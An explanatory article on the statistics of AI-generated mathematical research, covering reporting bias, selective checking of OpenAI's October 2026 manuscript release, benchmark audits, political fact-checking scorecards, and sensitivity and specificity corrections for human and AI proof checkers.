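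The formula above gives the reporting bias needed to turn a low success rate into 71%. If 1.5% of attempts succeed, as in the January database, mathematicians would have to be about 160 times as likely to write up a success as a failure. If 10% succeed, the ratio would have to be about 22. The true ratio could be quite different, since the models of summer 2026 were better than January's and many of the papers combine human and AI work. But few people write papers about failed attempts with a chatbot, so a ratio of 22 doesn't seem far-fetched.

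### A list of problems fixed in advance

Researchers can count failures by fixing the list of problems before anyone starts and then reporting on all of them. FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of this kind. Bloom, who created it with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, had criticised using his full list of Erdős problems to measure AI progress because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. From the 652 problems still open, he chose 68 conjectures for the benchmark whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

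Each AI system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, and no internet access or human help. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the statement on file.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs for $218 and proved one about prime factors for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

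The budget affects the score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the benchmark used a cheaper model's prices, which let Astra spend nearly twice the intended amount. With the extra money, Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score because its true cost, $405, was over the intended budget. Counting it would have raised the score from 2.9% to 4.4%.

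With further attempts, larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. Those five cost over $220,000 in computing, or more than $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 for each of the two solved in the benchmark run. Epoch AI does not treat the five as a benchmark score, partly because some conjectures had more attempts than others. Ten of Astra's 14 successful attempts were on problems 74 and 126, which it solved every time. More attempts at these two would have raised the success rate per attempt without solving any more conjectures. All 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed.

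The score is also imprecise because there are so few successes. The Wilson interval for 2 of 68 runs from about 0.8% to 10%, and by the rule of three, a model that solved none could still have a true rate of about 4%. On the scores alone, Astra's lead could be luck. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts on the two problems, which makes luck less likely, though the other models had only one attempt at each.

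Even with a fixed list, the result depends on what is counted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier test in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in a public library. The system resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. But some statements were parts or variants of the same problem, and the nine unambiguously settled only four problems.

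Astra's 3% score on FrontierMath Erdős is a success rate with problems attempted as the denominator, so it does not mean that 97% of Astra's claims were false. In the 66 attempts that don't count as successes, Astra either ran out of budget without a verified proof or, on problem 1, spent too much on a valid one. None of these attempts produced a false theorem. An error rate for published claims would have only the accepted proofs in its denominator. Lean has checked all of those, so the rate should be close to zero, apart from the risk of a bug in the checker or a mistake in the formal statement of a problem.

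The score also cannot measure how often Astra would be wrong if it wrote its proofs in ordinary language and nobody checked them in Lean. Some failed attempts may have contained a correct argument that Astra could not formalize within the budget.

### Withheld answers

The Lean check in FrontierMath Erdős holds back every proof that it cannot confirm. An AI system can also hold back answers on its own judgement, as one system in First Proof did when it declined five of ten problems. Suppose a system attempts N problems and gives R right answers, W wrong answers and no answer to the remaining U. Its record then needs two figures:

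Error rate per answer = W / (R + W)

Share of problems unanswered = U / N

A system can lower its error rate per answer by answering fewer problems. The table shows a hypothetical system that attempts the same 100 problems at three levels of caution.

| When the system answers | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate per answer | Share unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
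| When fairly confident | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10% | 50% |
| When almost certain | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0% | 90% |

The system is equally good at mathematics in all three rows. A company that reported only the error rate could cut it from 40% to 0% by changing one setting, but users would lose 50 of the 60 right answers.

The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses c points and a blank scores zero. The three settings then score 60 − 40c, 45 − 5c and 10. Always answering is best if c is below about 0.43, the middle setting is best between there and 7, and the most cautious one is best above 7. On a single problem, answering raises the expected score only if the system's probability of being right is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1.

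First Proof used a scheme of this kind in its third round, in October 2026. According to Jiang and colleagues, an incorrect solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank or openly partial answer received zero. A wrong proof takes up a referee's time, and under this scheme it can also lower the system's score.

Both figures are also needed to interpret Aletheia's results. Its verifier left 488 of the 700 problems (70%) unanswered, and 68.5% of the graded answers were flawed. A system that answered all 700 problems with the same error rate would have produced about 220 technically correct answers, compared with Aletheia's 63. To compare systems that withhold different numbers of answers, researchers can rank each system's answers by stated confidence and count the errors among, say, the top 50 from each.

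## Which claims get checked: selection in tallies of errors

A published claim may go unchecked for a long time. Checking a long proof can take an expert months, so most published claims get a quick reading at best. Checkers choose which claims to examine more closely, often for reasons connected with whether the claim is wrong. This *selective checking* can make a reported error rate much higher or lower than the true one.

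### Why checkers rarely take a fair sample

Prominent claims are more likely to be checked. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 include a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the result came with a Lean proof, and that within four days someone outside the company had repeated the computer check and a follow-up paper had appeared. Few of the other 721 manuscripts are likely to have received as much attention.

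Which claims get checked also depends on how easy they are to check. A counterexample to a conjecture can sometimes be confirmed with a short calculation, while a general proof has to be read from start to finish. Leech and colleagues class only 78 of the release's 372 main results, or 21%, as counterexamples. If readers start with those, the early record will mostly cover the results that were easiest to test.

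Some papers are so badly written that they put readers off. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", Infobae reports, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A badly written paper may well be more likely to contain a mistake, but the mistake is less likely to be found if readers give up on the paper.

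Suspicion has the opposite effect, because people look hardest at claims that seem wrong, and a confirmed error leads them to check whatever relies on it. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page manuscript from the same release on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results in the release, both unconfirmed when they wrote. If either result turns out to be wrong, someone will soon check the manuscript.

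Outsiders can't check some claims. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until outsiders can see the proof, they can't find errors in it, so the claim can only add to the denominator of a public tally.

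### The effect in numbers

Suppose that a share p of published claims is wrong. Checkers examine each wrong claim with probability a and each correct claim with probability b, and their verdicts are always right. Wrong claims that somebody checks then make up a share ap of everything published, and correct claims that somebody checks make up b(1 − p). Among the checked claims, the error rate is

ap / [ap + b(1 − p)]

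This has the same form as the formula for unreported failures, with checking in place of reporting.

If 1,000 published claims have p = 5%, a = 60% and b = 10%, checkers examine 30 of the 50 wrong claims and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The error rate among the 125 checked claims is 30/125, or 24%, while the errors found per published claim are 30/1,000, or 3%. A journalist could accurately report either figure, but the true error rate is 5%.

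The true rate falls between the two figures here, as it does whenever wrong claims are more likely to be checked than correct ones. Errors found per published claim cannot exceed the true rate, because checkers cannot find more wrong claims than there are. The rate among checked claims is too high because wrong claims are overrepresented among them. A reader who is confident that checkers favoured doubtful claims can therefore treat the two figures as lower and upper limits on the true rate.

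The bias in the rate among checked claims depends only on the ratio a/b. In the example, one claim is wrong for every 19 that are correct. Wrong claims are six times as likely to be checked, so the checked set has six wrong claims for every 19 correct ones, an error rate of 24%, as before. The table gives the rate among checked claims for other values.

| How likely a wrong claim is to get a check, compared with a correct one | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
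|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 0.5% | 2.6% | 11% |
| Equally likely | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Twice as likely | 2% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 6 times as likely | 5.7% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 times as likely | 17% | 51% | 83% |

Calculating the true error rate from the rate among checked claims requires knowing how much more likely wrong claims were to be checked than correct ones. This ratio is rarely known, and the result is very sensitive to it. A rate of 24% among checked claims implies a true rate of about 14% if wrong claims were twice as likely to be checked, and about 1.6% if they were 20 times as likely.

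More checking helps, as long as it includes claims that nobody suspected. If checkers eventually examine 90% of the wrong claims and 60% of the correct ones, the errors found rise to 4.5% of published claims and fall to 7.3% of checked claims, which gives the reader a much narrower range for the true error rate.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in a public repository. An unreleased model had written them during an internal evaluation on about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the 722 as the results the company judged significant enough to publish. They fall into 372 "result families" of related papers.

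According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234, or 6% of the problems posed) and solutions of special cases for another 27%. All 372 make up about 9% of the problems posed, which Leech and colleagues contrast with a 45% success rate that traces to an earlier OpenAI announcement. Unless the two sets of problems were equally hard, the drop doesn't show that the model got worse.

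About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalization. Lee gives the number as 300, which fits 42% of 722 manuscripts (303) much better than 42% of 372 families (156). If the percentage refers to manuscripts, about 419 of them had no complete computer check.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of the release. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the revisions to problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

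Those 14 revisions are hard to classify. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics, while Lee writes that several of the amended papers had mistakes that invalidated their results. Both descriptions may be right, since a missing citation and a false theorem would each have led to a revision. A careful tally would require checking each of the 14 individually.

The same events give at least six error rates.

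| Errors counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sign error | 372 families | 0.3% |
| 3 withdrawn manuscripts | 722 manuscripts | 0.4% |
| 3 withdrawn manuscripts | about 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof | 0.7% |
| 3 families, if each withdrawn manuscript belongs to a different one | 372 families | 0.8% |
| 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts | 722 manuscripts | 2.4% |
| 17 families, if each of those manuscripts belongs to a different one | 372 families | 4.6% |

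The per-family figures based on counts of 3 and 17 manuscripts are upper limits, because related manuscripts may be in the same family. The two manuscripts that relied on the faulty construction are probably in the same family as the one that contained the error. If so, the withdrawals affected one family in 372.

Each of these rates counts only the errors that somebody had found within a few days and treats every other manuscript in its denominator as correct, so none of them is the true error rate. The count of three is consistent with a wide range of true rates. If checkers had found half of the wrong manuscripts by the time of the withdrawals, there were six wrong manuscripts, or 0.8% of the total. If they had found a tenth, there were 30, or 4%. If they had found one in 50, there were 150, or 21%.

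Accounts differ on how the error came to light. Infobae, drawing on Scientific American, credits experts with detecting it, while Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. If the audit covered all 722 manuscripts equally thoroughly, three withdrawals and 14 revisions would be a fairly encouraging result. If specialists came across the mistake while reading in their own field, the count mostly reflects which fields had attentive readers.

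Thezvi is more optimistic. He thinks the model must check its own work fairly well, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few mistakes have come to light. Motivated critics do make it more likely that a wrong claim gets checked, and a release in which half the headline results were nonsense would probably have been exposed quickly. But he was writing within days of a release that, according to mathematicians cited by Infobae, could take months or years to understand. If a wrong manuscript had a 2% chance of exposure in the first week, a release with 25 wrong manuscripts would average half an exposure that week, and one with 100 would average two. Seeing few exposures in the first week therefore does little to distinguish the two releases.

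### The company's position and the missing failures

OpenAI describes the manuscripts in the release as raw research data, Infobae reports, and accepts that some of the results without a Lean proof could be faulty. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg. OpenAI says it welcomes peer review, will withdraw any manuscript it cannot fix, and will keep adding corrections and formalizations.

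OpenAI keeps a public revision history in the repository, so the number of withdrawn manuscripts can change at any time. It was still three in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* in early November and in Infobae's article of 29 November. Three is the last published figure, but it may not be a fresh count because Infobae relied on reporting from October. Even a fresh count of three could mean either that the remaining manuscripts are sound or that few people have worked through them.

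Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. OpenAI says its model failed to solve thousands of problems. Sutherland wants the company to publish them, and told Scientific American that this is how open science works.

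OpenAI has published the number of problems it posed, which it did not do for its ten results in the summer. A list of the problems would let outsiders see how hard the failed ones were and whether they resemble the solved ones. It would also help settle where the problems came from. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If the model chose some of its own questions, 9% is not a success rate on problems that mathematicians had been trying to solve.

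Someone has to read the 722 manuscripts to find out how many are wrong, because a list of failed problems would not show this. The failed answers would be more useful than the list, because they would show outsiders how often the model produced a confident but wrong proof and how reliably OpenAI's filters caught it. Leech and colleagues note that the company published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Unless OpenAI picked those ten at random, they are another selective sample.

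### Scorecards in political fact-checking

Journalists who fact-check politicians have faced the same problem for much longer. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site founded in 2007, rates each statement it checks on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire" and tallies each politician's ratings on a scorecard. A reader who sees that 40% of a senator's rated statements were false can easily conclude that 40% of what the senator says is false.

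PolitiFact's published principles explain why that doesn't follow. Its journalists look for statements that rest on a verifiable fact, seem misleading or sound wrong, matter, are likely to be repeated, and would make an ordinary person wonder whether they are true. This is sensible journalism, because readers gain little from checks of obviously true statements. But preferring statements that sound wrong makes PolitiFact more likely to check a false statement than a true one, so a is larger than b by design.

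In *Selection Bias? PolitiFact Rates Republican Statements as False at 3 Times the Rate of Democrats* (2011), Eric Ostermeier of the University of Minnesota counted about a year of PolitiFact's ratings. The site had rated similar numbers of statements from each party, but it put 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones in its two lowest categories.

This could mean that Republicans made more false statements that year, or that PolitiFact picked their statements differently. A rate of 39% is about 0.64 false statements for each statement not rated false, and 12% is about 0.14. If both parties made false statements equally often, the formula implies that PolitiFact's preference for false statements over true ones was about four and a half times as strong for Republicans as for Democrats. One may doubt that the difference was so large, but the ratings contain no information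 about the statements PolitiFact passed over, so they can neither rule it out nor show that the true gap between the parties was threefold.

Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler made a broader case against the practice in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They argued that fact-checkers do not choose statements by any method that would justify general conclusions about the people who made them. They also objected to verdicts that treat several facts in one sentence as a single fact, and to verdicts on predictions about events that haven't happened yet. These last two objections concern what counts as an error, so they would apply even to a random sample of statements.

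Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had themselves chosen their examples selectively, taking some from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently. She also presented evidence that established fact-checkers largely agree in their verdicts. The first point is a fair criticism of Uscinski and Butler's evidence. Agreement on verdicts supports the individual ratings, but it does not show whether a scorecard represents a politician's statements as a whole, because two checkers can agree about every statement they both examine and still examine an unrepresentative set.

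Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) suggests that fact-checkers differ greatly in which claims they choose to check. She compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that they seldom rated the same statement. A politician's record could therefore look different on the two sites even if neither made a mistake.

PolitiFact's editors have said much the same about their own tallies. When a research centre at George Mason University counted the ratings by party in 2013, PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, replied that the site judges individual claims and does not try to measure which party tells more falsehoods. His successor as editor, Angie Drobnic Holan, compared presidential candidates' ratings in a 2015 *New York Times* article, *All Politicians Lie. Some Lie More Than Others.* She wrote that the ratings were meant to show trends over time, not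 to be statistically representative. But a trend is reliable only if the journalists choose statements the same way throughout. A politician notorious for one false claim might get more suspicious attention the next year, which would worsen their ratings even if their behaviour had not changed.

The same effect can occur in AI-generated research. A laboratory that has just withdrawn papers will attract sceptical readers, and the errors they find will raise its count relative to laboratories whose work nobody is checking.

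### Bounds from an audit of SWE-bench Verified

Without knowing how checkers chose their claims, a reader can still work out the lowest and highest error rates that fit the evidence, as with the 300 results that experts read out of 4,000 in the newspaper story. If checkers examine n of N claims and find k errors, the true rate lies between

k/N and (k + N − n)/N

The gap between these *bounds* is (N − n)/N, which is simply the share of claims that nobody examined.

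SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. An AI system changes the code to solve a problem, and automated tests then decide whether the change works. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the problems, which it chose because AI models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. These errors are in the tests rather than in the AI systems' answers, but selective checking affects tallies of both in the same way.

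Searching among the problems that models failed was an efficient way to find flawed ones, but it makes 59.4% a poor estimate of the flawed share of the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so bad tests are bound to be unusually common among the failures.

The audit did not cover the other 362 problems. If all of them are sound, 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, or 16%. If all of them are flawed, the total is 444, or 89%. The strict upper limit is higher, because 59.4% was a minimum and some of the 56 audited problems with no reported flaw may also be flawed. The range from 16% to 89% is wide because the audit left out 72% of the problems.

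The range narrows if we assume that problems models usually solve are no more likely to be flawed than problems they often fail. In that case, at most 59% of the unexamined problems are flawed, and so at most 59% of all 500. The assumption is plausible because bad tests cause failures. But the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original programmer's solution can pass a test that would reject any other correct solution, so models may usually solve some of the flawed problems.

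A small random sample would narrow the range much more. If engineers drew 50 of the 362 unexamined problems at random and found flaws in five, the estimate for the 362 would be 10%, with a Wilson interval of about 4% to 21%, or 16 to 77 problems. Adding the 82 known flawed problems would give a range of about 20% to 32% for the whole benchmark, which is about 12 percentage points wide instead of 72.

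The error rate in the October release can be bounded in the same way. Three of the 722 manuscripts are known to be wrong, so the lower bound is 0.4%. If all of the manuscripts with Lean proofs are correct, the upper bound is about 419 in 722, or 58%. But Leech and colleagues point out that when they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Unless they do match, the upper bound is close to 100%. Sutherland expects most of the results to hold up, which makes the top of the range unlikely, but this is an expert's judgement, and the three withdrawals add little to it.

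### Random audits, weights and follow-up time

The most direct remedy is a *random audit*, in which the claims to be checked are chosen by lottery. The 419 or so manuscripts without Lean proofs would be a good place to start. If experts checked 60 of them at random and found six wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a Wilson interval of about 5% to 20%, or between 20 and 84 manuscripts. Drawing no more than one manuscript from each family would avoid counting a shared mistake several times, but the auditors would then have to adjust for family size.

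The auditors would also have to report a result for every manuscript they drew, because replacing an unreadable paper with a clearer one would make the checking selective again. Suppose that 44 of the 60 manuscripts were correct, six were wrong and nobody could follow the other ten. The auditors should then report that between 10% and 27% of the sample is wrong, depending on how many of the ten unreadable ones are wrong.

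A random audit takes up much of the experts' time with dull papers that are probably correct, so people who mainly want to find errors will prefer to check suspicious ones. If they select papers by a known rule, they can do this and still estimate the overall error rate by *weighting* the errors they find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results look suspicious. Experts check all 100 and find 20 wrong, then check a random 90 of the other 900 and find three wrong. The raw error rate among the checked results is 23/190, or 12%. But each of the 90 stands for ten results, so the three errors count as about 30, and the estimated true rate is (20 + 30)/1,000, or 5%.

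Survey statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each checked item is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection. The method fails if some items had no chance of being checked, like the unpublished Yang–Mills proof, because no weight can make up for a group with no observations. Large weights also make an estimate less precise. If the experts had found five errors among the 90 instead of three, the estimate would have been 7%. The method also can't correct an ordinary tally afterwards, because readers who pick papers on a hunch don't record how likely they were to pick each one, so the weights are unknown.

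Tallies of errors need a separate correction for time, because readers have had longer to find the errors in older results. Suppose that 4% of each year's results are wrong, and that readers find 30% of the remaining errors each year. They will have overturned 1.2% of a year's results after one year, 2.6% after three and 3.3% after five. Someone who compares the overturned shares of one-year-old and three-year-old results will think that the error rate has more than halved, even though it is still 4%.

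A *fixed follow-up period* removes this effect. The researcher counts only errors found within, for example, 12 months of each result's publication, and excludes results that have been public for less time. Anyone who compares OpenAI's three withdrawals with the withdrawal rates of human preprints should do the same, because a day of exposure is far shorter than the years that many human preprints have had. This method still counts overturned claims rather than wrong ones, and the comparison is fair only if readers search equally hard in both periods. If AI tools make old mistakes easier to find, the share of errors found within 12 months will rise even if authors are as careful as before.

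### What a raw tally can show

A count of errors with no denominator or sampling plan can still establish that a kind of failure exists, because one confirmed case is enough. The withdrawals of 7 October prove that a model that can produce formally verified research can also get a sign wrong, and that the mistake can get past whatever checks the company ran before publication. Similarly, the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified are good reason to repair or retire the benchmark, even if the other 362 are sound.

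A tally can also show how serious a failure can be. The sign error caused three manuscripts to fail, the one that contained it and two others that used the same construction. Even without an error rate, mathematicians can check which other manuscripts a result from the release depends on, and whether those have Lean proofs, before relying on it.

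## When the checkers are wrong, and how to correct for it

Even a random audit gives the wrong error rate if the auditors misjudge some of the claims. Passing a false theorem lowers the measured rate, while rejecting a sound one raises it. Researchers can correct for both mistakes if they know how often each happens.

### Misses and false alarms

*Sensitivity* is the share of wrong claims that a checker flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct claims that it passes. Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% reads 700 claims, of which 100 are wrong.

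| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Passed | 20 | 540 | 560 |
| Total | 100 | 600 | 700 |

The checker flags 140 of the 700 claims, so the reported error rate is 20%, while the true rate is about 14%. Only 80 of the 140 flags, or 57%, are right. The checker misses 20 of the 100 wrong claims and flags 60 of the 600 correct ones. It is twice as likely to misjudge a wrong claim as a correct one, but false alarms outnumber missed errors because there are six times as many correct claims.

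The checker's *precision* is the share of its flags that are right, and it falls as errors become rarer. If only seven of the 700 claims were wrong, the same checker would flag about six of them, along with 69 of the 693 correct ones. The reported error rate would be about 11%, more than ten times the true rate of 1%, and over nine in ten flags would be false alarms. A checker that works well on bad manuscripts can therefore greatly overstate the error rate of good ones.

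### The correction formula

Write p for the true error rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Wrong claims that the checker flags make up Se × p of all claims, and correct claims that it flags make up (1 − Sp)(1 − p). The reported rate r is the sum:

r = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives r = (1 − Sp) + p(Se + Sp − 1), and solving for p gives

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

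Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and it is now known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With a reported rate of 20%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the estimated true rate is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

The correction needs good values for sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the estimated true rate when a checker flags 20% of claims.

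| Specificity | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 11% | 8% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| 95% | 27% | 20% | 17% |
| 100% | 33% | 25% | 21% |

Specificity matters more here because most of the claims are correct. At a specificity of 80%, false alarms alone would account for all the flags. Suppose the checker passed 45 of 50 correct claims in a test. Its measured specificity would be 90%, with a Wilson interval from about 79% to 96%. Across that interval, with a sensitivity of 80%, the estimated true error rate would range from slightly below zero to 21%.

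A negative estimate means the checker flagged fewer claims than its measured false-alarm rate alone would predict. This can happen by chance when errors are rare, or because the checker's specificity is higher on these claims than on the ones used to measure it. Setting the estimate to zero makes it look sensible but doesn't fix the cause.

The formula also magnifies chance variation, because it divides by Se + Sp − 1. For 700 claims and a reported rate of 20%, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.7 increases it to about 4 points. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 60%, the divisor is 0.1 and the margin grows to about 30 points. If Se + Sp equals 1, the checker flags correct and wrong claims at the same rate, and no formula can recover the true rate from its flags.

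### How many errors human reviewers find

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers report. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight errors and sent it to reviewers from the journal's database. No reviewer spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, which is a sensitivity of at most 63%.

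*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger experiment with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. It used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Some reviewers were trained after the first paper, either face to face or with a self-taught package, but the training made little difference.

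*Keep calm and carry on* reports 418 to 522 reviewers per paper, so the averages are unlikely to be due to chance. For the lowest average, it reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the other errors, the standard deviation would be about 1.4. Some reviewers therefore found many more errors than others, or those who found one error were more likely to find another.

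Sensitivity also varied with the type of error, so a single figure of 30% would be too low for some types and too high for others. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

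Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If two reviewers each found 29% of the major errors independently, they would find about half between them, and three would find about 64%. But reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous errors, so extra reviewers probably add less than these figures suggest.

These experiments measure sensitivity per error. A reviewer may well reject a paper with nine major errors even after missing most of them, because each error is another chance to object, while a paper with one subtle error is much more likely to get through. The counts of planted errors also don't show how often the reviewers objected to something that was correct, so we can't use them to calculate the specificity that the correction formula needs.

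### How accurate AI proof checkers are

AI systems can check far more proofs than human referees can, and several teams measured their accuracy in 2026. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) built a test from the referee reports on 39 AI-written solutions from the second round of First Proof. They dropped the solutions from one AI system, whose proofs each contained many errors, and kept only the remaining solutions on which all the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, of which three were correct and 13 contained 24 separate errors between them.

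A checker had to quote the faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs as written. It found 66% when it first rewrote each proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and checked them one at a time. With either method, about three quarters of its objections matched an error that a referee had reported.

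The benchmark has only 24 errors, so the difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors. The Wilson intervals are roughly 35% to 72% and 47% to 82%, and they don't account for some errors coming from the same proof. The benchmark is even less informative about specificity because it has only three correct proofs. A checker that passed all three could still have a specificity as low as 37%.

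Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list of errors as complete, so they count any other objection a checker raises as a false alarm. If the referees overlooked errors, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did, some of those objections were right and the precision is higher than reported. They also drop the proofs on which referees disagreed, which removes some of the hardest cases, so a checker may do worse on an ordinary collection of proofs.

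The same team built a larger benchmark of 109 known errors from 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later announced corrections. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, found roughly 60% of them even after eight runs, with or without the rewriting. On proofs of competition problems, it found around 90% of the faulty steps. Using its sensitivity on competition problems to correct an error rate for research papers would therefore substantially underestimate the number of errors.

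Larger models also make mistakes when checking competition-level proofs. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on two sets of these proofs. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from about 81% to 86%. At 83%, Se + Sp − 1 is 0.66, so the correction formula would increase the margin of error by about half.

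The Ramanujan Challenge allows a fuller calculation because it includes a reasonable number of both correct and incorrect proofs. A group at the Technion in Israel invited people to prove formulas for constants such as π, and nearly all the entrants seem to have used AI. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan et al., 2026) compares human verdicts on 137 written proofs with those of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Human reviewers judged 54 correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed.

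Each AI grader judged every proof twice, the second time with AI-written summaries of possible problems in the proof and any accompanying code. Sorani and colleagues report that 7.1% of the verdicts without summaries passed a proof that the human reviewers had not accepted as correct. That percentage is out of all 411 verdicts, including those on correct proofs. Sensitivity depends only on the 249 verdicts on partial or flawed proofs, of which 29 (12%) were mistaken passes. The other counts in the table are also derived from the published percentages.

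| | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Partial or flawed proofs that the graders flagged (sensitivity) | 220 of 249 (88%) | 229 of 249 (92%) |
| Correct proofs that the graders passed (specificity) | 116 of 162 (72%) | 104 of 162 (64%) |
| All proofs that the graders flagged | 65% | 70% |
| Precision if only 10% of proofs were partial or flawed | 26% | 22% |

The summaries made the graders stricter, which reduced misses and increased false alarms. Without summaries, the graders flagged 65% of the proofs, close to the human figure of 61%, because most of their misses and false alarms cancelled out. In a collection where only 10% of the proofs were flawed, the same graders would flag about 34%, and three quarters of those flags would be wrong. If they flagged 25% of another collection, the correction formula would give a negative error rate.

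The graders caught serious flaws much more easily. Without summaries, they passed 4% of the seriously flawed proofs and 26% of the partial ones, so their sensitivity depends on whether a proof with a repairable gap counts as wrong.

The graders did worse on code meant to support a proof. Their verdicts matched the human ones 54.2% of the time, the same rate as a grader that labelled everything "partial". With summaries, agreement rose to 63.3%.

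The human verdicts can also be wrong. One person judged each part of a submission, with help from AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex. The figures above understate the AI graders' accuracy if the human and AI graders made unrelated mistakes, but overstate it if both overlooked the same flaws, perhaps because the human reviewers relied on similar AI systems.

### What goes wrong when experts check only the flags

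Teams with little expert time often have an AI system check every claim and ask experts to review only the ones it flags. This removes false alarms but leaves the errors the AI missed. In the example with 700 claims, experts who reviewed the 140 flags would confirm 80 errors and report a rate of 11%, while the true rate is 14%. They would learn the checker's precision but not its sensitivity. Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*, which arises in their field when only patients who test positive get a more thorough examination.

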